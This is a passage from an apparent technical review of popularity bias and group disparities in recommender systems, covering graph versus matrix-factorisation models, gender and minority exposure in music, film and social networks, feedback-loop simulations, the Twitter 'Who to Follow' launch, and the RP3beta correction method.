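The average item in the Tmall data has only 36 links. Recommended items should have more than this on average, because users' own choices are also concentrated on popular items. The paper does not report how popular those choices are on average. Still, the difference between the two models is small compared with how popular both models' recommendations are.

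Liu and colleagues trace much of this shared preference to the pairwise loss, which trains a model to score a chosen item above an unchosen one. A broad cross-section of users chooses each popular item, so training pulls the item's embedding towards the average user. The few users who choose a niche item pull its embedding in a direction specific to them. Popular items therefore line up along one direction in the embedding space. In a LightGCN model trained on MovieLens, an item's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity.

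The argument does not depend on message passing, and another result suggests that the shared mechanism also explains most of the gap between matrix factorisation and LightGCN. Liu and colleagues adjusted the trained user embeddings to separate personal taste from popularity. This reduced the average popularity to 967 for matrix factorisation and 1,001 for LightGCN, so the gap fell from 12% to about 3%. They reported average popularity only for Tmall, so the size of the gap may differ on other datasets.

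In another comparison, Lin and colleagues tested LightGCN and matrix factorisation on data in which every item appeared about equally often, so that recommending popular items brought no advantage. The two models had almost equal scores on NDCG, an accuracy measure that gives more credit for correct items near the top of the list. LightGCN scored 0.0117 and matrix factorisation 0.0116 on Douban, and they scored 0.0446 and 0.0438 on Gowalla. If message passing had made the bias much worse, LightGCN should have done worse on this test, unless better matching elsewhere made up for it. Penalising the leading singular value also improved both models by similar amounts.

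Tuning can change how matrix factorisation compares with a graph model. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, studied weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all embeddings slightly at every training step. Learning from an item's links can lengthen its embedding again, but only when one of those links is in the current batch of training examples. For an item with d links, the chance of this is

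1 − (1 − batch size / total links)^d

If a batch contains 1% of the links, an item with 25 links appears in 22% of batches and an item with 400 links in 98%. The less popular item therefore ends up with a shorter embedding, and the model tends to give it lower scores.

Loveland and colleagues trained matrix factorisation on MovieLens, Gowalla, Yelp2018 and Amazon-Book. As they increased weight decay, accuracy shifted from unpopular items to popular ones. Without weight decay, embedding length was only weakly related to popularity. The effect was strongest for loss functions that depend only on the angle between embeddings, because these losses give the model no other way to learn from length.

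LightGCN's accuracy changed little with weight decay. Loveland and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which builds popularity into the length of the embeddings at any weight decay. The measured gap between LightGCN and matrix factorisation could therefore be large or small depending on the weight decay chosen for matrix factorisation. Embedding size and training time can also change the gap, so a comparison is only informative if the models have had similar tuning.

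### Separating the causes

The largest part of the amplification appears to be common to models that compress choices into short embeddings. Matrix factorisation almost completely removed the long tail on Douban, and popularity dominates the leading pattern both with and without message passing. Popular items receive higher scores, and short recommendation lists then give them an even larger share of the slots.

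Message passing probably adds to the amplification, but the best direct estimate is modest, a 12% increase in average popularity for LightGCN on Tmall. The gradient argument of Chen and colleagues is a reason to expect an increase, but it describes how influence grows with an item's degree, and a 64-fold difference in influence does not mean 64 times as many recommendations. For models of normal depth, the evidence on whether adding layers increases amplification is mixed.

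Training objectives and data can outweigh this addition. NCL recommended less popular items than matrix factorisation despite using the graph, and SGL did better than most non-graph models on both datasets in the 2022 study. LightGCN was the most popularity-biased of seven models on MovieLens but the third least biased on LastFM. These differences are at least as large as the 12% on Tmall, so we cannot predict from message passing alone whether a recommender favours popular items more than one without it.

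## How connections between similar people widen group disparities

A recommender can treat groups differently without data on gender or ethnicity. If women play more songs by women than men do, a woman's past choices partly reveal her gender. The users who play the same songs as she does will also include a higher proportion of women than the user base as a whole. This is a form of homophily, the tendency of links to join people of the same group. In a user-item graph, it appears as people in the same group choosing the same items.

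Group size and activity also matter, and their effects can oppose that of homophily. Suppose 22% of users are women, and action films make up 50% of women's choices and 72% of men's. If gender had no effect on who shares films with whom, 78% of a woman's neighbours would be men, and 67% of her neighbours' choices would be action films. If homophily made half of her neighbours women, men's choices would have less influence and the figure would fall to 61%, closer to the women's own 50%.

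A less active group makes up a smaller share of the data than of the population. If each woman made half as many choices as each man, women would supply 12% of the links. The system would also have less data about each woman.

### Men's and women's film genres

In *Crank up the volume*, Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) compared eight recommenders on MovieLens ratings of action and romance films. The data contained 207,002 ratings of 904 films by 981 men and 278 women, the same numbers of men and women as in Tsintzou and colleagues' test. Action films made up 72.1% of the men's choices, 50.2% of the women's and 67.5% overall, which implies that men made about 79% of the choices. Men were 78% of the users, so a difference in activity between men and women cannot explain the results.

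The table shows each method's accuracy and how far its recommendations departed from users' histories. The departure is the sum of the absolute bias disparities for the two genres, so it doesn't show the direction of the shift.

| Method | Type | Accuracy (NDCG) | Departure, women | Departure, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MostPopular | Same ranking for everyone | 0.480 | 2.52 | 0.66 |
| ItemKNN | Similar items | 0.524 | 2.10 | 0.99 |
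| UserKNN | Similar users | 0.572 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| BPR | Matrix factorisation | 0.616 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| RankALS | Matrix factorisation | 0.446 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| WRMF | Matrix factorisation | 0.507 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| BiasedMF | Matrix factorisation | 0.200 | 1.23 | 2.66 |
| SVD++ | Matrix factorisation | 0.167 | 0.80 | 2.36 |

Both neighbour-based methods, ItemKNN and UserKNN, increased the share of action for men and women. The paper reports increases of about 50% and 20% but does not make clear which figure applies to which group. Men started at 72%, so a 50% increase would have put their share above 100%. Women therefore probably went from 50% to about 75% action, and men from 72% to about 87%. The methods strengthened men's existing preference for action and introduced one for women, who had not had it before.

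BiasedMF and SVD++ did the opposite and brought both groups close to an even split. Lin and colleagues describe this as fairer for women, but it may just reflect poor ranking. Both models were far less accurate than recommending the most popular films to everyone, and random lists would also have been close to an even split because action films made up 52% of the catalogue.

WRMF was much more accurate and stayed closer to users' histories. It recommended slightly more action to men and slightly more romance to women, which widened the difference between them. Neighbour-based methods can therefore harm a minority by overriding its taste, while a model such as WRMF can exaggerate the differences between groups.

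A second test used crime and science fiction, where men and women had similar tastes. Science fiction made up 70% of the men's choices and 67% of the women's. The neighbour-based methods again amplified the majority preference, but no method departed significantly further from one gender's preferences than from the other's. This was despite women being a smaller minority than in the first test, at 16% of users. A small group therefore suffers in this way only if its tastes differ from the majority's.

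Recommender systems can disadvantage users by country as well as by gender. Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated repeated music recommendations and found that most models reduced the share of local artists. In the long run, this reduction most affected users from less represented countries, such as Finland. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven algorithms on Last.fm listening data and found that most intensified popularity bias for female users, pushing them more strongly towards popular music.

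### Women and men among music artists

Provider fairness for artists concerns whether women get a comparable share of the recommendation slots. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020) studied two Last.fm datasets in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*. In the dataset with more artists, women and mostly female bands made up 17.7% of the artists but only 15.8% of the most popular fifth. All four recommenders they tested gave male artists a larger share of recommendations than they had in users' histories. Recommending the most popular artists produced the largest increase.

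A second test used only users who gave more than 60% of their choices to women, and the bias reversed. The neighbour-based method now amplified the preference for women, while a matrix factorisation method stayed closest to users' histories. So the algorithms amplified whichever preference was dominant. This test had only 100 users from one dataset and 400 from the other. The methods also chose five artists from ten that each user had already played, so the results are weak evidence of how people discover new artists.

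Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, tested full recommendation lists from ALS, a matrix factorisation method, for 112,291 Last.fm users. Women artists received 25.44% of the top-ten slots, almost exactly their 25.26% share of past listening. Yet the first woman appeared at position 6.77 on average, and the first man at 0.61, where 0 is the top of the list.

Much of this gap could come from sorting users by taste rather than from ranking women low. If women held a random 25.44% of the positions in every list, the first woman would appear on average at position 2.9 and the first man at 0.34, counting from zero. In the actual lists, both appeared later. Ranking women low would delay the first woman but bring the first man forward, so both can come late only if some lists are almost entirely male and others mostly female. The overall share of women can therefore match listening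 history even though many listeners rarely see a woman near the top.

Book recommenders show a similar pattern. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) found that recommenders trained on users' choices reliably reproduced each user's own balance of male and female authors. Recommenders trained on explicit ratings did so less.

A group's total exposure also does not show how many of its members benefit. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, simulated five rounds of recommendation and retraining with 187,471 artists, of whom 21.7% were women. Women were recommended less than they would be under an equal split, and a smaller fraction of women than of men shared their group's exposure. The system's re-ranking of its lists affected the results more than the simulated users' choices did, even when those users were 10% more likely to listen to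 men.

*Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found that Italian listeners still have limited awareness of these disparities. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) studies political content using bots that mimic male or female viewing patterns. It also simulates collaborative filtering with two genders that start with no political differences. However, the simulated algorithm has a built-in weak bias towards sources associated with users of the same gender, and some settings strengthen this bias greatly. The simulation can therefore show how a small bias grows, but not that collaborative filtering creates a gender gap without an initial bias.

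### The algorithmic glass ceiling

Social networks recommend people to follow, so their users are also the items. In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica and two colleagues at Columbia University published a model of how such recommendations affect a minority. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) and Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, describe its steps:

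1. A new user joins. The user is red with probability r, which is less than 1/2, and otherwise blue.
2. The newcomer considers someone to follow. With probability η, this is a random user. Otherwise, the newcomer picks a random user and considers someone whom that user follows, which favours people with many followers.
3. If the two have the same colour, the newcomer follows the person. If not, the newcomer does so only with probability ρ, and otherwise tries again.
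4. Once recommendations begin, only some links form this way. For the others, the system starts from an existing user, takes a random walk of two links and recommends the person at the end. The user accepts by the same colour rule.

For example, let r be 0.3 and both η and ρ be 0.5. If newcomers considered only random users, red users would receive about 26% of the links, because most newcomers are blue and prefer blue users. Copying other people's links lowers this to about 23%. A two-step walk lands on a red user only 22% of the time, because its first step reaches red users less often than their share of the population, and they are the most likely to link to other red users.

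Stoica states the general result as a theorem. In each group, the share of users with k followers falls roughly as 1/k^β for large k, and a larger β means fewer users at the top. For any r between 0 and 1/2 and any ρ between 0 and 1,

β(red, with recommendations) > β(red) > 3 > β(blue) > β(blue, with recommendations)

Suppose β is 3.1 for red users and 2.9 for blue users. Each tenfold increase in the number of followers reduces the ratio of red to blue users by a factor of 1.6. If recommendations change the values to 3.2 and 2.8, the factor becomes 2.5. This decline in the red minority's share as follower counts rise is the glass ceiling. If ρ were 1, colour would not affect links, and the algorithm would have no bias to amplify.

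The researchers also examined likes and comments among 550,000 Instagram users, using data collected before Instagram began suggesting accounts. They calculated whom two standard algorithms, a two-step random walk and Adamic-Adar, would have recommended. Adamic-Adar scores two people by their shared connections and gives less weight to connections who have many links.

Martineau (2018) reports in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* that women made up 54% of the sample. Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photos as with women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with women's photos as with men's. The figure for women was 48% for ten or more connections, but it fell to 36% for ten or more recommendations from the Adamic-Adar algorithm and 30% for the random walk algorithm. The article presents these figures as percentages of all women, but they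 are probably women's share of the accounts that reached ten, since the 48% for women and the matching 52% for men add up to 100%.

The two sources differ on women's share of the top users. Martineau writes that women made up 54% of the most engaging 0.1% of users, whereas The Morning Paper describes a chart in which women were already under-represented among the most connected accounts. In both, the recommendations would have lowered women's share.

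The theorem does not directly cover this case, because women were the majority on Instagram. The researchers instead attribute the result to men's stronger homophily. The network is real, but nobody saw or responded to the recommendations, so the study does not show what happened after Instagram launched its own feature.

### When a minority gains exposure

Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, found that recommendations can also favour a minority. They started from 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, with users divided by age. They then changed group labels and moved links to create networks with different group sizes and levels of homophily. They defined a group's homophily as

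h = share of the group's links that stay within the group − group's share of users

A group is homophilic if h is positive, heterophilic if h is negative, and neutral if h is zero. In a group with 10% of the users and an h of 0.4, half of its links stay inside the group.

In each of 20 rounds, a random 20% of users received three recommendations, drawn from people two links away. These users accepted one each on average, and the system then retrained on the enlarged network. The researchers compared ALS, Adamic-Adar, random choice and SALSA, a random-walk method that Twitter used.

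Homophilic minorities received more than their share of the recommendations, and ALS and SALSA increased this advantage over time. The minority gained even in a network where both groups were homophilic. A heterophilic minority received less than its share, and its exposure fell slightly further. Adamic-Adar and random choice had much weaker effects. Whether users picked the first recommendation or a random one made little difference.

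In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) studied a wider range of combinations in artificial networks of 1,000 people, varying each group's homophily from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. They usually set the minority at 30%. In each of 30 rounds, everyone gained one recommended link and lost a random one. They measured the minority's share of the top 10% of users by PageRank, a score that is high for people followed by other high-scoring people.

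Three of the five algorithms (personalized PageRank, Twitter's Who to Follow and a count of two-step paths) had similar effects on the minority's visibility. They lowered it when both groups had a homophily of 0.8 or when both were heterophilic. They could raise it when the minority had a homophily of 0.9 and the majority 0.7, and they changed it little when only one group was homophilic.

A simplified calculation explains most of these results. Assume that everyone makes the same number of links and that all members of a group choose them in the same way. For a minority with a share s of the users,

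share of links received = s + s · h(minority) − (1 − s) · h(majority)

share of two-step recommendations = share received + (share received − s) · (h(minority) + h(majority))

The table shows the values these formulas give for the 2018 example and for networks from the two simulation studies. The values for the 2022 networks don't account for the extra links that popular people attract, and the results shown for those networks are those of the three similar algorithms.

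| Network | Minority's share of users | Links received | Two-step recommendations | Reported effect on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: same preference for own group | 30% | 23% | 22% | Loses |
| 2021: homophilic minority, neutral majority | 10% | 14% | 16% | Gains |
| 2021: both homophilic | 30% | 34% | 37% | Gains |
| 2021: heterophilic minority, neutral majority | 30% | 23% | 24% | Loses slightly |
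| 2022: both at 0.8 | 30% | 26% | 23% | Loses |
| 2022: minority 0.9, majority 0.7 | 30% | 35% | 38% | Can gain |
| 2022: minority 0.8, majority 0.2 | 30% | 63% | 63% | Little change |
| 2022: both at 0.2 | 30% | 47% | 38% | Loses |

Graphs therefore do not always harm minorities. When homophily predominates, two-step recommendations widen any existing gap between a minority's share of the links and its share of the users. The minority gains if s · h(minority) is larger than (1 − s) · h(majority), and loses if it is smaller. A group with 10% of the users thus needs more than nine times the majority's h to gain. When links mostly join different groups, two-step recommendations narrow the gap instead, which is why the minority in the last row loses part of a large initial advantage.

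The more links minority members make per person, the more their own preferences count in the first formula relative to the majority's, which helps the minority if it is homophilic.

The calculation predicts that the heterophilic minority in the 2021 study would get less than its 30% share, but fails to predict that its exposure would keep falling. It also leaves most of the Instagram result unexplained. With preferences of only 1.2 and 1.1, men would receive about 47% of both links and recommendations, barely more than their 46% share of users. The large drop for women occurs among the accounts that the algorithms recommend most, and the formulas do not describe how exposure is spread within a group.

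The choice of algorithm can also change the outcome. The fourth method that Ferrara and colleagues tested recommends people who follow the same accounts as the user. It produced the largest changes in both directions, and often reduced the minority's visibility when the minority was more homophilic than the majority. The fifth, Node2Vec, recommends people with similar embeddings and had smaller, more balanced effects. It was also the only method that made follower counts more equal, while the other four directed more links to people who already had many.

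Fabbri and colleagues likewise found that inequality between individuals grew in both groups and in every network, fastest with ALS and SALSA. In the network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the most followed 1% of that group had more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. A group can therefore gain exposure while most of its members gain none.

The findings about gains and losses over repeated rounds come only from simulations. The 2021 study began with a real network but altered it, while the 2022 networks were entirely artificial. In the 2021 simulations, users formed links only through recommendations and accepted them without regard to group, although homophily could affect that choice too. These findings would be hard to test by observing a real platform because, as *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) points out, observational studies lack a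 baseline showing how the network would grow without recommendations.

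## What happens when recommendations change the graph

A recommender that retrains on its users' choices changes the data it learns from. Each round of this feedback loop has four steps:

1. The system recommends a short list to each user.
2. The user accepts something from the list, ignores it, or chooses something else.
3. Each choice adds a link to the graph.
4. The system retrains on the enlarged graph and makes new lists.

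### When a gap grows, settles or shrinks

Suppose popular items hold a share x of the N links in the graph and receive a share f of the K links that users add in one round. Their new share is

x + K/(N + K) · (f − x)

The share rises if f is larger than x and falls if f is smaller. Since users also choose things on their own,

f = p · a + (1 − p) · o

where p is the fraction of new links that come from recommendations, a is the popular items' share of accepted recommendations, and o is their share of the choices users make unaided.

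For example, popular items might hold 60% of the links and make up 90% of accepted recommendations but only 50% of unaided choices. If half of the new links come from recommendations, popular items receive 70% of new links, so their share of all links climbs towards 70% and levels off. If only a fifth do, popular items receive 58% of new links and their overall share falls slightly, although the recommender is the same. In the first case, the share can climb past 70% if the system reacts to the new links by recommending popular items even more, which raises their share of accepted recommendations above 90%.

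Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, ran this loop on ratings from MovieLens and Netflix until the distribution of popularity stopped changing. At each step, every user replaced their oldest link with a new one, usually from a list of 20 recommendations. The system recommended items similar to those the user already had, and measured similarity as

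similarity of items i and j = users who chose both / (d(i) · d(j))^θ

where d is an item's degree. With θ = 0, popular items have a large advantage. With θ = 1, the division favours obscure items.

When users chose only from recommendations, the Gini index of item popularity on MovieLens rose from 0.67 to 0.88 with θ = 0 and fell to 0.31 with θ = 1. On Netflix, it rose from 0.82 to 0.95 with θ = 0 and fell to 0.28 with θ = 1. Moderate corrections for popularity did little to reduce the final inequality, which hardly changed until θ passed about 0.6. High values of θ also made the recommendations less accurate.

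The recommender could produce more inequality than users would by choosing items in proportion to their popularity. Those users would sometimes pick an obscure item, but recommendations add no links to an item that is in no user's top 20.

The order of the θ values mattered too. Switching θ from 1 to 0 brought back all of the inequality, but switching from 0 to 1 removed only part of it. An item that has lost all its links has no users in common with any other item, so the system can no longer recommend it. For the same reason, even θ = 1 led to high inequality when the researchers made the data much sparser.

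### Twitter before and after Who to Follow

Zeng and colleagues also found that popularity became more unequal over time in real data from Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens, but these data do not show what would have happened without recommendations. The launch of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature comes closer to an experiment. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after.

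On July 30, 2010, Twitter began launching a feature that showed three suggested accounts beside each user's feed, and it reached all users within about a week. Users added an average of 7.7 million links a day before the launch and 9.5 million afterwards, an increase of about 22%. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for the day of the week and growth in the number of users, and Twitter released no other major product at the time. Counting clicks on the suggestions would have been less reliable, since some people would have followed the same accounts anyway and others may have seen a suggestion and followed the account later.

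Su and colleagues then grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch. After the launch, accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new followers about 15% faster, and those with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. The share of new links going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%.

Su and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect, but the popular accounts did not grow faster than the others in percentage terms. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for accounts with 100 to 1,000. Increases of 50% and 15% would raise these rates to 0.15% and about 0.35%. Smaller accounts were still catching up, but more slowly than they would have without the feature. For these two groups, Who to Follow amplified inequality relative to natural growth, but not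 relative to the existing distribution of followers.

The share of new links that the followed person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%, probably because popular people rarely follow strangers back. The share of new links that connected a user to a friend of a friend rose from 72% to 75%.

### Why popular accounts gained more

Su and colleagues model the recommender as a two-step random walk, like the one in the glass-ceiling model. They assume a random network that keeps only the number of followers and followed accounts for each user. To build it, one cuts every link into an outgoing half and an incoming half, then pairs the halves at random. In such a network, the chance that the walk from user i ends at another user j is

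(followers of j / L) · (1 − ε)

where L is the total number of links and ε is a tiny correction for walks that return to i. The reason is that the second step leaves along an outgoing half, and random pairing gives j a share of the incoming halves equal to j's share of all followers. An account with a million followers in a network of a billion links would receive about 0.1% of all recommendations.

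The theorem thus gives popular accounts more recommendations, but the same number per follower. They gained more from the feature because their natural growth was slower. If recommendations add c new followers a day for each existing one, and an account with x followers naturally gains g(x) a day, then

relative boost = c · x / g(x)

This boost rises with x whenever natural growth is less than proportional to followers. If c is 0.05%, an account growing by 0.1% a day gets a 50% boost and one growing by 0.3% a day gets about 17%, close to what the researchers observed.

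One probable cause of the slower natural growth is that popular accounts' followers have many followers in common. An account with 1,000 followers could reach about a million followers of followers, or 1,000 per follower, while an account with a million followers could reach about ten million, or only ten per follower.

Users also accepted suggestions of popular accounts more often. In October 2015, the acceptance rate for the most popular accounts was more than three times the average. Su and colleagues suggest that people trust names they know, or that the system has too little data to recommend obscure accounts well.

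It is hard to say how much this mattered in 2010. The figures above imply that the feature increased the follower counts of the largest accounts by about 0.05% a day, and those of accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by 0.045%. These rates are so similar that slow natural growth alone can explain most of the gap. A large difference in acceptance would have widened the gap further, unless Twitter also recommended popular accounts less often per follower. Twitter did so in 2015, probably because it had adjusted the algorithm to increase diversity.

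### How far the Twitter result reaches

The researchers had to use data from 2015 because Twitter no longer had its recommendation logs from 2010. In 2015, recommendations per follower differed by at most a factor of two between accounts of any size, which fits the theorem fairly well. But by then the algorithm had changed, and many people used Twitter on phones, where suggestions were less visible. The 2015 data can therefore support the general mechanism, but not estimates of how large each part of it was at the launch.

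The random network is also a strong simplification because it leaves out communities and homophily, which can make a two-step walk favour one group over another. The real recommender was more complicated too. *WTF*, Twitter's 2013 paper on the service (Gupta, Goel and colleagues), describes a longer random walk that selects about 500 accounts close to the user. A second algorithm then scores the accounts that these 500 follow. The standard version combined the results of about 20 algorithms.

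Comparing the weeks before and after a launch shows only the short-term effect. Some of the extra links might have formed later anyway, and people who joined Twitter afterwards may have reacted differently. Su and colleagues also doubt that anyone can define what a social network would look like without recommendations. People might instead turn to general lists of accounts to follow, which could favour popular accounts even more.

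In June 2024, Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, introduced "starter packs", lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can create and others can follow with one click. Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, estimate that starter packs had produced 20% of all links between accounts on Bluesky by the end of that year, and up to 43% on a single day. Four weeks after being added to a pack, accounts had gained 85% more new followers than accounts outside the packs with similar follower counts, age and activity. Accounts that appeared in many packs had been more popular from the beginning, and their lead grew. The comparison could not account for offline fame. Even so, recommendations by people seem able to concentrate attention much as an algorithm does.

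On the blogging site Tumblr, recommendations favoured popular accounts but made users' choices less alike. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, found that the typical account followed through a recommendation had about ten times as many followers as the typical account that users found themselves. They compared people who had joined Tumblr within 30 days of each other and had followed the same first few accounts in the same order. The next accounts these people followed varied more among those who used a recommendation than among those who did not. Tumblr reshuffled its suggestions at every visit, which may explain the variety. Studies therefore need to measure popularity bias and sameness separately.

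### Effects that appear later

The 2023 simulation study *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* tests the effects of recommendations over longer periods. Its network starts with 100 people in two equal groups, and five more people join at each step. Newcomers first link to strangers, preferring similar people, and then to some of their new contacts' contacts. For a limited period, the system also suggests a random friend of a friend to each person, and people accept half of these suggestions. The researchers compare each run with one in which nobody receives recommendations.

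While the recommendations lasted, links were spread more equally among people than in the network without them. After they stopped, inequality rose sharply and ended up higher than it would have been without any recommendations.

The delayed effect comes from a difference between generations. If 100 people have 20 links each and recommendations give each of them 30 more, everyone has 50 and the Gini index is 0. If 100 newcomers then join without recommendations and make 20 links each, the index rises to 0.21. The older users now have a large advantage, and in the simulation they became a smaller and smaller minority. The delayed effect shrank when users had to drop a link for each suggestion they accepted, so that recommendations did not add to anyone's total.

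A second recommender, which suggested people with similar embeddings, increased inequality during and after the recommendations. It favoured people with long embeddings, who collected links from many others. Inequality grew from the start in the simulations by Fabbri and colleagues, but they compared each network with its own starting point, not with natural growth.

Recommendations can also affect links that no algorithm suggested. If Ann follows a suggestion to connect with Ben, a newcomer who meets Ben can then meet Ann through him. In the simulation, the share of newcomers' links that depended on a recommended connection grew while the suggestions continued and stayed level after they stopped. When the researchers prevented newcomers from meeting people through recommended connections, the mixing of the two groups returned more quickly to its natural course.

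These effects make real platforms hard to study. In the simulation, a before-and-after comparison overstated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering (how often a person's contacts know each other) by about a factor of two, and it gave the wrong sign for the embedding-based recommender. A test that gave recommendations to only half of the users underestimated the effect of both recommenders on inequality, because the other half also gained links from the recommendations. The Twitter comparison avoids much of the before-and-after error because the change was sudden, but four weeks is too short to detect delayed effects.

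### Repeated recommendations of films, products and music

Evidence on the long-run effects of recommending items comes mainly from simulations. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining, starting with a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. It tested a method based on similar users, the matrix factorisation method BPR and a list of the most popular films. In each round, every user picked a film from their recommendations with a probability that depended only on its position in the list. The simulation then added the film to the user's history with an estimated rating.

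With all three methods, the recommended films became more popular on average and fewer films appeared in anyone's list. These changes were largest with BPR. Users' histories drifted away from their original mix of genres, and the histories of men and women became more similar. Most of this convergence came from the women, whose histories moved towards the original average of all users. Men had supplied 75% of the ratings, so that average was already close to men's taste.

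Much of this follows from the simulation's design, in which users never rejected a film because they disliked the genre and never found one on their own. Mansoury and colleagues note that the recorded histories changed, not the users' real tastes. Still, a system trained on such histories would have less and less information about what women actually liked.

Groups can lose out through another feedback loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* points out that people who receive less relevant recommendations use the system less, which leaves it with even less data about them.

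The title of the February 2026 study *The Diversity Paradox revisited* refers to earlier findings that recommendations can broaden what each person consumes while concentrating everyone's consumption on the same items. The study has a more realistic design. It simulated two years with monthly retraining, using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 Last.fm users. It tested eight recommenders, including the graph-based NGCF, SGL and SpectralCF.

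For each choice, a simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. When following it, the user picked one of its top 20 items, each with probability proportional to its score. Otherwise, the user chose unaided from a set in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone, 40% were items the user had often chosen before, and 20% were new to the user. The simulations used adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

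Two Gini indices measured diversity. The individual index measures how unevenly a person's consumption is spread over the items they have chosen, and the collective index measures how unevenly everyone's consumption is spread over the catalogue. After two years, people with higher adoption rates generally had more even consumption, though the difference was slight on Amazon and clear on Last.fm. Collective inequality changed little on Last.fm but rose with adoption on Amazon. With SpectralCF, for example, it rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 when users relied on them completely.

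At any fixed adoption rate, however, individual consumption became less even month by month, with every recommender and on both datasets. Recommendations cannot be the only cause, because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero. Simulated users who chose unaided often returned to their old favourites, which by itself makes consumption less even. The effect of recommendations is the difference between users with and without them at the same date, and by that comparison recommendations usually made individual consumption more even. The study therefore goes too far in concluding that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

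Consumption can become more even without becoming broader. A user who splits their listening equally between two artists has an individual index of 0, which is lower than that of a user who plays ten artists but has a favourite. On Last.fm, SpectralCF spread users' listening more evenly over artists they already knew but brought obscure artists almost no new listeners.

Collective inequality also increased over time, but at a slowing rate, and seemed to approach a limit. The size of the increase depended on the recommender. On Amazon, purchases became most concentrated under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 (a neural network that also uses information about users and items), which more than doubled the overlap between users' histories. At the start, these three recommended only 2%, 7% and 4% of the catalogue, respectively, while the other five covered 39% to 71%. A recommender's coverage on the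 first day may therefore help predict the effects of repeated use. Whether it uses a graph was less informative, since NGCF and SGL pass messages between neighbours but concentrated purchases less than BPR, which does not. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) likewise found that some recommenders made shoppers more alike and others preserved their differences.

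### How real users choose

The simulations differ most in what they assume about users.

| Simulation | How users choose among recommendations | What they choose unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Mostly from the top of the list | Popular items or random ones |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Mostly from the top of the list | Nothing |
| *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* | Accept half of them, whoever they are | Newcomers link to similar strangers and their contacts |
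| *The Diversity Paradox revisited* | In proportion to the system's scores | Popular items, old favourites and a few new items |

None of these rules lets users reject a recommendation because it doesn't suit them. Users can do so in the 2023 model of the amplification paradox, where they choose by utility. The rules also leave out the preference for well-known accounts that Su and colleagues observed on Twitter. If users accept popular suggestions three times as often as average, a simulation with random acceptance will underestimate how much popular accounts gain.

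Simulations in which every new link comes from a recommendation overstate the influence of recommendations. On Twitter, the extra links after the launch made up only about a fifth of all new links. Counting accepted recommendations can also exaggerate their influence. Aiello and Barbieri cite an estimate that 75% of clicks on recommended products on Amazon would probably have happened without the recommendation. An 80% adoption rate in a simulation where users would otherwise choose independently therefore represents a much stronger influence than 80% of clicks on a real site.

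Most of these simulations also assume that tastes stay the same. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) study what happens when tastes change in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a matrix factorisation system predicts how likely a user is to enjoy each item. Seeing an item strengthens a user's opinion of it, so users enjoy items with positive scores slightly more than predicted and items with negative scores slightly less. The system corrects its predictions, which makes the scores more extreme, and users then react more strongly again.

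Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items vary in every dimension of the embedding, the user's embedding gets longer at every step unless it starts at exactly zero. The system's description of the user's taste therefore never stabilizes. But this effect comes entirely from the assumed drift. If users enjoyed items exactly as often as predicted, the expected correction would be zero and the embedding would stay where it was. The experiments with political videos, in which attitudes hardly changed, give little support for such drift, at least in the short run.

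## Methods that reduce the advantage of popular items

A designer can weaken the effect of popularity in a graph recommender by changing its random-walk scores, message weights, training loss, or trained embeddings. These methods target different causes of the bias and need different amounts of retraining.

### Dividing the walk's score by popularity

RP3beta, which Christoffel, Paudel and colleagues introduced in *Accurate, Diverse, and Scalable Recommendations with Random Walks* (2015), starts from the three-step random walk and divides each item's score by a power of its degree:

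new score(u, i) = score(u, i) / d(i)^β

The walk favours popular items because more paths lead to them, and β controls how strongly the method corrects for this. Setting β to 0 leaves the scores unchanged, while at 1 an item ranks highly only if the walk visits it more often than its popularity alone would predict.

In the small graph, the walk from user 1 reaches A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/8, and A has two links while B has one. A β of 1 gives both items a score of 1/8. A β of 0.5 makes A's score 1.4 times B's, the same ratio as in an untrained two-layer LightGCN. The software library irspack's default β of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.3.

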